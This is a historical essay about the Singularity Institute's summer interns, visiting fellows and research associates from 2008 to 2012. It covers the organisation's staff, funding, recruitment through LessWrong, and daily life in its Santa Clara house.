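# The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows and research associates, 2008–2012

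## The Singularity Institute and its need for people

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small Californian charity that studied what happens when machines become smarter than people. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also changed the name on some of its older web pages, which is why "MIRI" appears in posts from 2009.

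Between 2008 and 2012 the Institute ran several programs for people outside its staff. It began with summer interns in 2008 and 2009. Visiting fellows followed. They were volunteers who stayed for between a week and three months and received room and board. In 2011 the Institute added a summer Rationality Boot Camp and an unsalaried program for research associates, who stayed where they already lived. Research fellows, despite the similar title, were members of the Institute's own research staff.

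### From building AI to making it safe

The Institute began as an engineering project. In March 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, used a mailing list to call for a foundation that would turn "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design on paper, into working code. In his message, which survives in a reply titled *Re: NOW: What needs doing* (1999), he thought a few million dollars would be enough to start. The money would pay him and perhaps a few others to finish the design, and pay someone to approach Silicon Valley tycoons. A website would recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

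He got something much smaller. Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Institute in 2000, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The exact day, 27 July, comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary compilation that needs some care. For instance, it dates the Institute's blog launch to July 2007, though KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) is dated 28 May, and it gives both 2012 and January 2013 for the change of name. Its dates for the main appointments agree with the Institute's own documents.

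The Institute initially stated on its tax returns that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was its name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. Yudkowsky described the idea in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as "goal architectures for benevolence". The main difficulty is keeping the goals good as the AI changes itself. A program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the part that holds its goals, so a good goal at the outset guarantees little about the goal after a thousand revisions.

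In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for AI development, which it cancelled in 2003. Over the same years, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If great intelligence brought good morals with it, the best plan would be to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. If it doesn't, a self-improving AI with the wrong goals could be a catastrophe, and someone has to solve the problem of goals before anyone finishes building one.

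In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2007 its stated purpose became the development of "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. From 2010 it also included fostering a research community and, more broadly, improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology. In February 2011 the staff still described their work as groundwork for an eventual project to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team.

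The Institute based this worry on an argument in its 2011 plan that AI could improve rapidly once machines were better than people at designing it. The machines could then improve their own intelligence, and each improvement would make the next one easier to find. The Institute called this an intelligence explosion. It considered one directed at the wrong goals an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

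Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. The Institute almost immediately faced the question of how an agent should decide when it can edit its own source code, including the code that makes its decisions.

### The staff

In early 2008 the Singularity Institute had very few people. Tyler Emerson had been executive director since March 2004. The institute's May newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), lists him in that post and Michael Anissimov as advocacy director. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had become director of research in September 2007. Yudkowsky was a research fellow and spent much of his time writing.

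Michael Vassar replaced Emerson at the start of 2009 and took the title of president. He announced the move on 16 February in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). He had a biochemistry degree and an MBA, had served in the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, and came from an online music licensing firm in New York. He had also raised money for the Institute as an outsider, including a $200,000 challenge grant in summer 2007, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. In his announcement, he promised to recruit "talented Research Fellows" for in-house work and to find outside scholars the Institute could support with grants. In late 2011 he gave up his salary to start a medical company but kept the title for the moment. Edge's *Michael Vassar* lists him as president until January 2012.

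Anna Salamon was already involved with the Institute when Vassar arrived. Vassar named her as one of the people who had worked on a tool for forecasting technology, and that spring she did the first screening of applicants for the summer. By February 2011 she was one of four full-time employees. Carl Shulman had been connected with the Institute since at least August 2005, when he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. Shulman did years of volunteer work, including several papers, before the Institute hired him as a researcher at the end of summer 2011.

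Jasen Murray ran the visiting fellows program in its later period and resigned at the end of summer 2011 to pursue a business opportunity. Luke Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 as an unpaid intern. He became a salaried researcher around the time Murray left, and executive director in November, nine months after his first contact with the Institute. He confirmed this last appointment in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). He described his starting position both as "intern" and as "visiting fellow", and the Institute generally used these titles loosely.

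### The money

The Atkinses paid for much of the early work until November 2002, when personal financial trouble forced them to stop. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) passed on a message from Brian Atkins, who said their finances were the only reason for the decision. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, became the main patron a few years later, starting with a matching campaign for $100,000 over the winter of 2005–06.

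In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Murray and others and published his notes, which are the best source on the budget. The staff estimated in the interview that the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. The firmest figure is the institute's gross receipts for 2009, $631,794, which Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, emailed afterwards.

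Timelines Wiki reports that in November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, close to a fifth of the Institute's receipts that year. The Institute later recovered some of the money through legal action.

Four salaries made up a little under half of the spending: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, about $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Salamon. The fellows program cost about $15,000 a month. The Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology that the Institute had held every year since 2006, brought in roughly as much as it cost.

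### Why people were the shortage

At that meeting Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity, and the answer was more or less no. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, though they liked to keep some in reserve in case they met someone great they wanted to hire. They were waiting for the groundwork and the team to be in place.

Everyone's work that month helps to explain this. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar was trying to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects like diet. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia, and two others were preparing work for a conference on general AI. According to the notes, the people working on Friendly AI theory itself at the time were the visiting fellows. This is a little surprising for an organisation founded to work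 on Friendly AI, and it suggests that the fellows served less as trainees than as a good part of the research effort.

Muehlhauser made the bluntest case that the Institute was short of people. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, in late 2011, he repeatedly gave out his email address and estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". The thinking was done, he said, and was in blog posts, emails and people's heads. But no one at the Institute had time to write it up, and his own promotion had just taken a member away from the research team.

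This is only partly convincing. In the same talk he listed unsolved technical problems, such as how to keep an AI's goals consistent when its picture of the world changes, and said he would love to have a mathematician of Terence Tao's calibre working on them. Solving them required new ideas, which a fast writer would not have supplied. In the discussion under the transcript he also conceded that, of four papers he named as done or in progress, only one could count as significant research progress. The Institute probably lacked both writers for its arguments about risk and strategy and mathematicians for its theory. It's less clear that it had theoretical ideas to spare, and outsiders such as Karnofsky doubted that it had the right team at all.

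Money was also a factor. By late 2011 Muehlhauser was saying that the Institute was short of both researchers and funding. Under its August 2011 plan, if donations held steady, the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates, who drew no salary, and expand the volunteer program. It would hire two more full-time researchers only if donations rose by $500,000. Unpaid roles allowed the Institute, which had four full-time salaries to pay, to add many more people than it could afford to hire.

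It also had nowhere obvious to hire from. In the plan, the Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That was a slight exaggeration, since it often worked with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied such risks among others. No university department trained Friendly AI researchers, so credentials counted for little, and Muehlhauser told his audience that they didn't need a doctorate. He had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even for an unpaid place, until Louie Helm, another volunteer, persuaded him to over Skype.

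The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the Institute's first 12 years as largely "movement-building", intended to gather supporters and a pool of potential researchers. By then the Institute had sold the Summit and handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, so it could concentrate on research.

### LessWrong

Most of that pool came from LessWrong, a community blog open to anyone, which Yudkowsky set up in February 2009. He had been writing about rationality, meaning reasoning accurately and acting on the result, on *Overcoming Bias*, a site the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. Yudkowsky's long series of essays, which readers call the Sequences, gave newcomers a shared vocabulary.

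Muehlhauser said the Institute had its best-known researcher work on a rationality blog because nobody can run an intelligence explosion a dozen times and learn from the failures. People have to reach the right conclusions by argument alone, in a subject where ordinary biases do a lot of damage. The Institute therefore needed people who were unusually good at reasoning before it could usefully talk to them about AI, and the blog would both train such people and help the Institute find them. He admitted that many people didn't see the connection. This explanation also suited an organisation whose founder liked writing about rationality, but recruits did come.

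When LessWrong began, it banned discussion of AI until after April 2009. The Institute had to exempt its own first appeal there, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, because summer was close. It admitted that it had settled little and was "seeing who's out there". Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. The Institute also asked for any of a long list of strengths, from brilliance at mathematics to reliability with mundane tasks.

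By August 2011 the Institute claimed that LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 20 cities. Timelines Wiki reports that many visiting fellows first encountered the Institute through the site. Readers also gave money. Muehlhauser guessed that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010, accounted for a fifth or a quarter of one summer's matching campaign.

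Even so, the Institute seems to have thought that too few of its potential recruits were strong in mathematics. Its 2011 plan included visits to universities and programming contests and, if it could raise the money, a two-week summer course for Mathematical Olympiad contestants. It also hoped that Yudkowsky's books would reach "the technical researchers we need", which suggests that it had not yet found enough of them through the blog.

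### The programs by date

- Summer 2008: the first summer interns, from June according to Timelines Wiki.
- Summer 2009: a second summer group. The Institute later counted this as the start of the visiting fellows; the appeal for summer 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), dates the program from June 2009.
- December 2009 to March 2011: visiting fellows all year round, starting with the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009).
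- June to mid-August 2011: the Rationality Boot Camp. A shorter Rationality Minicamp took place the same year.
- From 2011: the research associates, who still had their place on the team page when the Institute opened its new website in February 2013 with MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013).

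## The summer programs of 2008 and 2009

### The interns of 2008

Few records remain of the Institute's first summer program. A short entry on Timelines Wiki dates its launch to June 2008 and describes young researchers and students working with the Institute's staff. The entry is second-hand, based on a review of the organisation that Brandon Reinhart posted on LessWrong. The wiki calls the program "a key method for developing talent", but it describes the visiting fellows a year later in much the same way, and it lists no names or numbers for either.

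Two people who had been at the summer programs commented on the Institute's December 2009 appeal, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One, who had been an intern in 2008 and dropped in on the 2009 program several times, remembered the experience as fun and very educational, and said that ideas tried out on people there still influenced their writing. The other had been present in both summers and agreed with Anna Salamon, who had written in the appeal that working with this crowd transformed her world. Neither mentioned how many interns there were, where they lived or what they worked on. The Institute began developing its forecasting website, The Uncertain Future, in 2008, and the interns may well have worked on it.

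Even people who followed the Institute seem to have heard little about the summer of 2008. When Salamon asked for volunteers in spring 2009, a reader who had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky asked her what the hurry was. The reader knew of only three things at the Institute that might have a schedule: Vassar's new job, the "Summer of Code projects" and LessWrong. The reply was that summer suited students and that there would be new projects "if we have a summer interns group", with no mention of a group the year before. The 2008 program was probably small and informal, but this is a guess based on how little was said about it.

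In 2008, Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build a general AI. OpenCog started that July with support from the Institute and from Novamente, an AI company, and Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research, ran it. The OpenCog interns were separate from those in the Institute's own program that summer, and the number of interns in that program is not on record.

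The two programs also involved different work. OpenCog's listing for the 2009 Summer of Code described it as software for developing "safe and beneficial" general AI, and as the umbrella for the Institute's applied research, so its students were writing parts of an AI. Salamon's call the same year also sought programmers, but for "non-AI" software, and none of the projects she proposed involved building an AI. The Institute was sponsoring an attempt to build general AI while recruiting other people to work out why such an attempt might be dangerous. OpenCog remained central to Goertzel's work at the Institute until 2010.

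### Salamon's call in spring 2009

Salamon posted the *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* some time between mid-February 2009, when Vassar announced that he was president, and the end of April, when LessWrong's ban on discussing AI ended. She thought a program was likely but wasn't yet certain. She offered a summer in the Bay Area among people with similar interests, with some possibility of staying on. She didn't specify the dates, the number of places, or who would pay for food and rent.

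She required capability, rationality and an interest in reducing existential risk, but set no minimum standard for any of them. There was also no accepted test of rationality, so she relied a good deal on her own judgment of people's emails.

The other qualities on Salamon's list were meant to be optional. She wanted mathematicians and philosophers of "dazzling brilliance", people who had published academic papers and understood how journals and grant applications worked, and people who could learn a new science quickly by reading. She also welcomed programmers, event organisers, and anyone who was good with people or could write or sell. The list also included the ability to keep a project going with little supervision and get the dull parts done, and ended with any unusual competence that the Institute needed without having realised it.

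She later added economics to the list in the post and reassured readers that they didn't need everything on it. Rationality, general competence and unusual skill in one area would be enough. Strictly, this turned the optional list into a fourth requirement, but the list was so broad that it can't have excluded many people. It seems to describe the skills that an organisation with a handful of staff was missing.

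In the same addition, the Institute said it would give special consideration to young people who showed promise, but that it was mostly looking for people who were "older and have actual past success". The Institute was in a rush because summer is convenient for students, but summer is much less convenient for people with careers and mortgages, and the call offered no wages.

Applicants emailed Salamon at her personal address. They had to explain why they were interested, what skills they would bring and what evidence they had for those skills. The call suggested including a résumé and project ideas, but it didn't ask for references or set a deadline. Salamon did the first screening, and the call said that after some correspondence "we" would decide whether to ask for more. It's impossible to tell whether the program was hard to get into, because the numbers of applicants and rejections are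 unknown.

The proposed projects were mostly reading and writing:

- Better forecasts of progress in AI, with wide ranges of probability and attention to the known biases in human judgement.
- Academic papers on the risks of AI, to start a literature where there was hardly any.
- Courses in rationality, which volunteers would help to write or test.
- Anything else that improved people's understanding of what humanity was up against.

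Salamon's topics for the papers included takeoff speed, meaning how fast an AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and what she called genie problems, in which a machine grants a wish as worded and not as intended. She also wanted someone to work out what kinds of goal systems arise easily in an AI, and what portion of them would be foreign to human values. The Institute's whole case depended on that portion being large, since otherwise even careless builders would usually produce an AI with goals compatible with human values. In 2009 the Institute was fairly sure that the portion was large, and it was asking summer volunteers to help write the papers arguing this.

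### How Mike Blume got there

Among the recruits, Mike Blume's route to the institute is the best documented. Kaj Sotala, by then a visiting fellow himself, interviewed him in spring 2010 for *Travel diary, days 38-47*, written under the online name xuenay. Blume had been a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara. His roommate told him to read the webcomic XKCD, which mentioned the link-sharing site Reddit, where he found links to Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias*. He was still a Christian and found them very uncomfortable. The essays on self-deception persuaded him that he already knew which side of the argument about God was right and had been putting off admitting it. When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly questions, and became one of its more highly ranked authors.

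Salamon was passing through Santa Barbara with Steve Rayhawk and proposed a meetup for LessWrong readers. The next day she talked to Blume about existential risk. As he remembered it, she argued that because extinction would kill billions, a person with one chance in a thousand of preventing it did as much good as someone who was sure to save millions. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara to join the program.

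This is an expected-value argument, which multiplies the size of an outcome by the probability of bringing it about. With a world population of nearly seven billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody comes to about seven million lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the probability, and one in a thousand is very high for one volunteer's influence on the fate of the species. Nothing in Blume's account suggests where that figure came from. With one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives. Saving seven lives would still be worthwhile, but it's a different sort of reason for leaving a doctorate.

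It is also unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative. A commenter under the Institute's appeal of May 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, pointed out that successful warnings might prevent a small, early AI accident that would have frightened governments into proper regulation. People would then grow complacent and suffer a larger accident later. Another commenter had already answered that nobody could guarantee success, but that a good outcome without anyone taking responsibility would be blind luck, and no one else was close to taking it. That is a reasonable argument for having such an institute, but a physics student couldn't use it to judge what difference he would make by joining.

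Blume never went back to physics. He told xuenay that he had gone into it for the sake of knowledge, an ideal he still found beautiful, but that "there were things that needed to be taken care of first".

### Fifteen people in Santa Clara

According to Salamon, 15 LessWrong readers gathered in the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a set of projects on existential risk. The program began in June, when LessWrong was four months old.

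The Institute posted biographies of the 2009 fellows and a list of the year's accomplishments on its website, and linked to both in its appeal the following May. Only Blume's biography is quoted elsewhere, and it lists just his two universities and his subject. Information about the rest of the group comes from passing remarks. One participant was a software developer from Sweden who spent five weeks of his holiday there and worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. Blume helped with a paper by Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay, and he mentions someone named Justin who could drive. It isn't clear that all of these people lived in the house.

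The available evidence doesn't fit Salamon's preference for older people with a record of success. Blume was about 24 and partway through a doctorate. The Swede had a background in computer science but less than a year's experience in the software industry. They may have been the two youngest people in the house, but it seems more likely that the people who could spare a summer were mostly young. One sceptic commenting on the December appeal asked why an organisation with such an ambitious aim was drawing on a mainly amateur pool like LessWrong when it could look to Google, Intel or IBM.

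In that appeal, Salamon reused most of her list from the spring and added several new traits, including management experience, extraversion, legal knowledge and "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any way in which an applicant differed from the typical LessWrong reader. She had just spent a summer with 15 typical LessWrong readers, and she presumably added these traits because she had found the house lacked them.

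The Swede's list of what he did in his five weeks is the closest thing to a record of the working day, since no one wrote down a timetable, if there was one. He worked on The Uncertain Future and on the website for the Singularity Summit, planned for early October in New York. He also wrote with Shulman and Tarleton and read a "massive amount" of papers and books. In between, he played games, took trips to San Francisco and elsewhere, and talked about strange forms of decision theory. Some of the projects were finished when he left, and others were still going in December. He thought his advantages were his technical training and the focus to keep working at things.

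That's a lot for five weeks, and several of the items have little to do with one another. The Institute seems to have been trying to find out what each person was good at, while getting some of its own chores done. A research group that wanted a particular result would be unlikely to organise its people this way.

Blume's experience supports this reading. He learned some economics and did some mathematical modelling for the paper with Kaas and Hay, but decided not to specialise in papers because people like Kaas were much more productive at them. He liked computers, so he drifted into technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where people in the house could discuss their projects, and a network that people working elsewhere could use to connect to it. By the following spring he had concluded that he could help most by getting a programming job and paying for the food and housing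 of two or three full-time interns.

When Blume arrived there was one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. Justin had a licence, but Blume didn't think anyone else did. Blume learned to drive so that he could help out. He found shopping for the house "daunting", but by 2010 he had come to like cooking one pot of food for ten people and having others do the same for him. He said that, despite the washing-up, he would rather live like that than alone.

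The house also had a library, and one of the 2009 interns complained that Salamon had forgotten to advertise it. Readers asked for a catalogue, and Blume, who signed as "House Librarian", posted a spreadsheet he had made by scanning barcodes with his webcam. It listed the house's books and Wii games and where each was kept, including the living-room floor. One reader bought a book because of it. Another hoped that seeing what the volunteers were reading would reassure people who were hesitating to apply.

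### Being good enough

Some people hesitated to apply because they doubted they could contribute. The Swede said his biggest worry beforehand had been that he was nowhere near talented enough. This turned out not to be a problem, although he still thought he was much less talented than most of the others. His main regret was lurking for so long before getting in touch. The intern who praised the library had also had doubts. Salamon knew of more than one "brilliant, capable person" who had stayed away for this reason. She advised people to apply anyway and let the Institute reject them if necessary, because losing a recruit would hurt it far more than reading an extra application.

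Modesty was one cause. Another, according to several commenters, was *So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer*, an essay Yudkowsky had written in about 2002. He explained at length that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough to build a seed AI, which starts simple and improves itself. Everyone else could give money or compete for a few places for programmers who weren't geniuses. One commenter had got the impression that "only the cool kids can play with us". Another said that nearly everyone he had discussed it with outside the Institute had drawn the same conclusion.

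Yudkowsky replied that the essay described the team that would build the final AI, and that people who wanted to work for the Institute in other roles shouldn't apply it to themselves. He agreed that it needed updating and said he hadn't looked at it in a long while. He also said that Salamon and others of what he called "the Vassarian lineage" were better than he was at cooperating and could work with a much wider range of people. For years the Institute had publicly advised would-be helpers to send money unless they were geniuses. Salamon was now asking for people who could organise an event or fix a website, but some of her best readers still believed the old advice. At least one commenter whom the essay had put off applied that day.

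### The weight of the testimonials

Nearly all of this praise appeared under posts meant to recruit more people. The participants who commented there were writing under their host's post and knew that applicants were reading. Two of them were staying in the house again when they wrote. Blume was living there too, and his interviewer was a fellow guest. At most five of the 15 left any account of the summer, and someone who had been bored or miserable in Santa Clara had little reason to comment months later on a thread for prospective applicants.

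On the other hand, the threads were open and often rude. Commenters attacked Yudkowsky's essay, the Institute's failure to publish technical papers and its choice of LessWrong as a place to recruit. Judging by their comments, none of these critics had been there for the summer. A serious falling-out in the house might well have come up in the threads, so the lack of any complaint is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

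The accounts are more useful on matters their writers had no reason to slant, such as the car, the Summit website and the worry about talent, than on how much people learned. One participant commented under the 2010 appeal that he had learned "a hell of a lot" and now really understood the field of existential risk and AI, where before he had been guessing. He may be right, but people often feel that way after a summer with confident, likeable people who agree with one another, whether or not they are correct.

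What people did afterwards is better evidence than what they wrote, because it required them to give something up. Blume gave up his doctorate. The Swede went home to his job but was back in the house by mid-November, looking for work as a programmer in the Bay Area so that he could donate part of his salary and take part in more projects. The intern who liked the library had also returned, to write papers. So at least three of the 15 were living in the house or had come back to it by the end of the year. They clearly valued the place, though this doesn't show that the summer's research was any good. The Institute had also found some people who would stay, which was one of its aims for the summer.

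## The rolling Visiting Fellows program, December 2009 to March 2011

By the end of 2009, some of the summer group were living in the Santa Clara house again, and the Institute decided to take newcomers year-round. Salamon (2009) announced on LessWrong, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, that the "new and better version" of the summer program had arrived. On 1 December, Tom McCabe, a LessWrong reader at Yale, forwarded her post to SL4, an older mailing list about the same subjects.

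People could now apply at any time and come when it suited them. Staff answering questions under the post said there would be no fixed sessions for most of the year, though they might try to have several people start together in the summer. They recommended coming in another season if possible, because there would be fewer new arrivals and each would get more attention from experienced people.

### The terms

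A first stay would last between three weeks and three months. The Institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but provided no stipend. Staff described these stays as a time for exploring possibilities, building relationships and finishing some projects. They would invite some of those who "prove useful" to stay on, and could then arrange a stipend.

The program was cheap for the Institute. Staff estimated that it cost about $1,000 per person per month, including some international flights. They told applicants not to be deterred by an expensive flight from Australia or the need to bring a partner. Paying one's own way might help a borderline candidate but did not guarantee a place, because space and staff attention were also limited. People who cared about existential risk and could cover their own costs could probably stay in the guest room for up to a week.

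Attending cost more for people with jobs. One reader had published papers, organised events, worked as a programmer and knew some mathematics and philosophy, which covered much of Salamon's list, but he had a mortgage and couldn't take a month off without pay. A doctoral student in statistics at Iowa State didn't expect a long block of free time for a year and a half. Staff told the student that the program would probably still be running by then, but that sooner was better because the Institute was currently getting high returns on money and time. The program closed about sixteen months after the call for applications.

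### Who the Institute wanted

Salamon kept the three requirements from the spring and added to the list of optional traits. Management experience, for example in a large organisation, now came first, followed by social skills and then by extraversion or an interest in forming strong communities. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was fourth, though she may not have put the list in order of importance.

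The last item was "cognitive diversity". Being different from the typical LessWrong reader counted only if it made the applicant more likely to notice something the group was missing. This was a sensible criterion, but it was awkward to advertise on LessWrong because most people who saw the request there were typical LessWrong readers.

An 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school asked which skills to develop. Salamon suggested an email, then also answered publicly for other readers. She put rationality first, meaning the ability to weigh evidence fairly when it was confusing and emotions were strong, and to act on the result. She warned that acting on large, abstract conclusions helps only if the person has reached them carefully, and could make things worse if they reason poorly. Next she listed mathematics, physics, programming or analytic philosophy, with programming perhaps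 the most useful because it also earned money. She also recommended many social skills, including sales, tutoring, management and talking to strangers, as well as reliability with details and regular exercise. Her advice would prepare someone at least as well to run an organisation as to do research on AI.

In May 2010 Salamon made a last-minute appeal for applicants for that summer. The minimum stay had dropped to a week, and the program still covered flights, room and board. She now asked for a résumé and a few sentences on why they were applying, a shorter application than in December, when she had asked people why they were interested, what skills they offered and what evidence they had of those skills, with project ideas optional.

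Salamon no longer listed the three requirements separately. She instead described several kinds of people who should especially apply, beginning with those who had start-up experience or could enter an unstructured environment and create useful projects for themselves and others. She no longer mentioned management in a large organisation, where a manager usually inherits the kind of structure that a start-up founder has to invent. After running the house continuously for half a year, she had presumably seen which kind of experience it required.

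She also asked for people who were good at creating communities, people seeking long-term careers that might reduce existential risk, and people with high analytic intelligence who tended to win mathematics competitions. A commenter who had taught high-school students doubted this last preference. In the commenter's experience, students who were good at competitions and little else often attempted only the problems they were confident of solving, and adapted badly to unfamiliar ones. The objection was fair, because research on Friendly AI consisted almost entirely of unfamiliar problems, but it applied only to some of the winners.

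### Nineteen emails

The December post drew 19 emails fairly quickly. Salamon gave this figure in the comments under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* after one applicant asked for an acknowledgement in case a spam filter had caught their email. The filter had caught that email but none of the other 18.

Other applicants were also waiting for replies. One who asked how long a reply usually took received an apology and was told that many emails were still unanswered and that a first response would probably take one to three days. Someone who had written on 10 January had still heard nothing when they posted a comment asking whether their message had arrived. The Institute had urged hesitant people to write, and was now at some risk of losing them because of its slow replies.

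Nobody published how many of the 19 were accepted. By May, LessWrong readers were upvoting commenters who merely announced that they had applied. One of them saw this as the community's way of encouraging people who feared they weren't good enough.

### The old essay

That fear had a lot to do with Yudkowsky's old essay, *So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer*. Four commenters in the December thread said it had discouraged them or given them the wrong idea of who the Institute could use. Four is a minimum, because people it had discouraged completely would not have been reading calls for visiting fellows.

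Yudkowsky said in his defence that he had been describing only the final programming team. This was true, but readers of the essay could not have known it, because the only helpers he had mentioned were donors and programmers. He also told people writing to him rather than to Salamon to mention things like the International Math Olympiad. Yudkowsky and Salamon therefore had different standards for different kinds of work, and only Salamon's applied to visiting fellows in December 2009.

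Commenters then discussed Java at length. Yudkowsky had written several pages on how the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then added that the team would probably write the AI in Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. Several readers found this absurd. He explained that in 2002 he had wanted a language that was reasonably fast, ran on many processors, had a large company behind it and "above all is not C++". He had also expected the program to be much bigger. He now thought that anyone who could write an AI at all could write it in C, an older and plainer language, "because AI is not a coding problem".

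That remark showed more clearly than his first answer how out of date the essay was. In 2002 he had been planning to hire programmers. By 2009 he thought the difficulty was knowing what to program, and he said he couldn't sit down and write a Friendly AI yet. There was no programming team, so nobody could be turned away from one.

### Google or LessWrong

One commenter called LessWrong a "predominantly amateur talent pool" and asked why the Institute didn't recruit from Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky replied that those companies were "not nearly high-end enough". For the final team, he wanted Olympiad medallists in mathematics and programming, other young superstars, older ones with experience, and as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group. He said the professional skills he needed didn't exist anywhere, so he looked for general talent and speed of learning. He said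 it was impossible to write a job advertisement for such people, and that LessWrong was probably as close as anyone could get. Salamon's side of the Institute, he added, was welcome to recruit Google employees for management, marketing and other support.

He was right that nobody could hire an experienced Friendly AI researcher. When a newcomer asked in the same thread whether there was an online community for the subject, other readers said there was no active, good-quality one, and together they could name only four or five people working on the problem. But a blog wasn't a good place to find Olympiad medallists. A commenter who had known many stars of the programming Olympiad, and was now doing a doctorate, also doubted that they were the right people, because skill at small, well-defined problems didn't necessarily carry over to building up a body of work or predicting which line of research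 would be fruitful. He had also met plenty of brilliant people at Google, which was trying to attract much the same crowd with far more money.

He suggested giving guest lectures at Google and at national Olympiad training camps. Someone replying for the Institute thought both were worth doing and said the Institute knew alumni of the American mathematics and computing camps who could recommend a speaker. This was the most useful result of the dispute, and it may have influenced Salamon's request for competition winners the following May.

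The original critic wasn't satisfied and asked where the technical work was, particularly the mathematics of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. He was rude, and other readers accused him of being an old troublemaker under a new name and proposed a ban. But politer people had the same question. One called Yudkowsky a brilliant blogger who hadn't visibly done anything else of value, and cited the academic rule that unpublished work doesn't count.

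Yudkowsky said writing up the theory for a journal was a lower priority than his book on rationality. He regarded academic publication largely as a status game, and expected each demand he met to be followed by another, from inventing something to publishing it, then finding prominent supporters, then convincing the whole field. He thought a philosophically competent person who had read the right books could already reconstruct the theory from his notes. He added that he could easily have attached Greek symbols to it, and that earlier decision theorists had fooled themselves by doing so.

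Yudkowsky's critics had the stronger arguments. A commenter, apparently the programmer and decision theorist Wei Dai, said that he could understand the idea from the notes and get inspiration from it, but that they were too vague for him to look for flaws, which a scientific publication should at least let readers do. Someone who got stuck reconstructing the theory, he added, couldn't tell whether the fault was their own or Yudkowsky's. Another reader argued that a few excellent technical papers would attract the one-in-a-million people Yudkowsky wanted far better than a book on rationality would. This seems right for mathematicians, who would want to see the mathematics before moving to Santa Clara. A comment that also seems to be Dai's pointed out that most donors couldn't judge AI research themselves and had to rely mostly on status.

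Karnofsky raised the same complaint in February 2011, telling the staff that he saw little in their record that impressed him and that their publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of doubtful relevance. The staff said they were trying to publish more in academic journals, and blamed the thin record partly on frequent changes of direction. As one sign of outside approval, they mentioned that Google had hired a friend of the community for its general AI team and might soon hire another.

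### Life in the house

Kaj Sotala, who arrived in early April 2010, kept the best record of the house in this period, a travel diary under the name xuenay. Some entries are about events at the house and others are about what he might do with his life. His interview with Mike Blume covers days 38 to 47 of his stay, which would be roughly mid-May.

Blume, by then a veteran of the program, was handing over care of the computers to Louie Helm. He spent his days in the sunroom with Rolf Nelson, building a start-up called Honest AI. The site was meant to collect extracts from newspaper reviews of popular science books and show the most persuasive ones for and against each book. If a respected science writer had called a book's thesis bogus in the *New York Times*, Blume wanted readers to see that "front and center". Nelson wrote the program that searched the web for reviews, and Blume designed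 the pages. Blume was using the experience to look for a permanent job.

He enjoyed the company and said there were interesting conversations "at all hours", often with someone who knew the subject he was curious about. People sometimes left a mess or didn't do the dishes. Anyone writing a paper could usually get the journal articles they needed because enough residents still had working library logins from their old universities. Staff said in the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* thread that the Institute would probably buy library access from Stanford or San Jose State if these logins expired.

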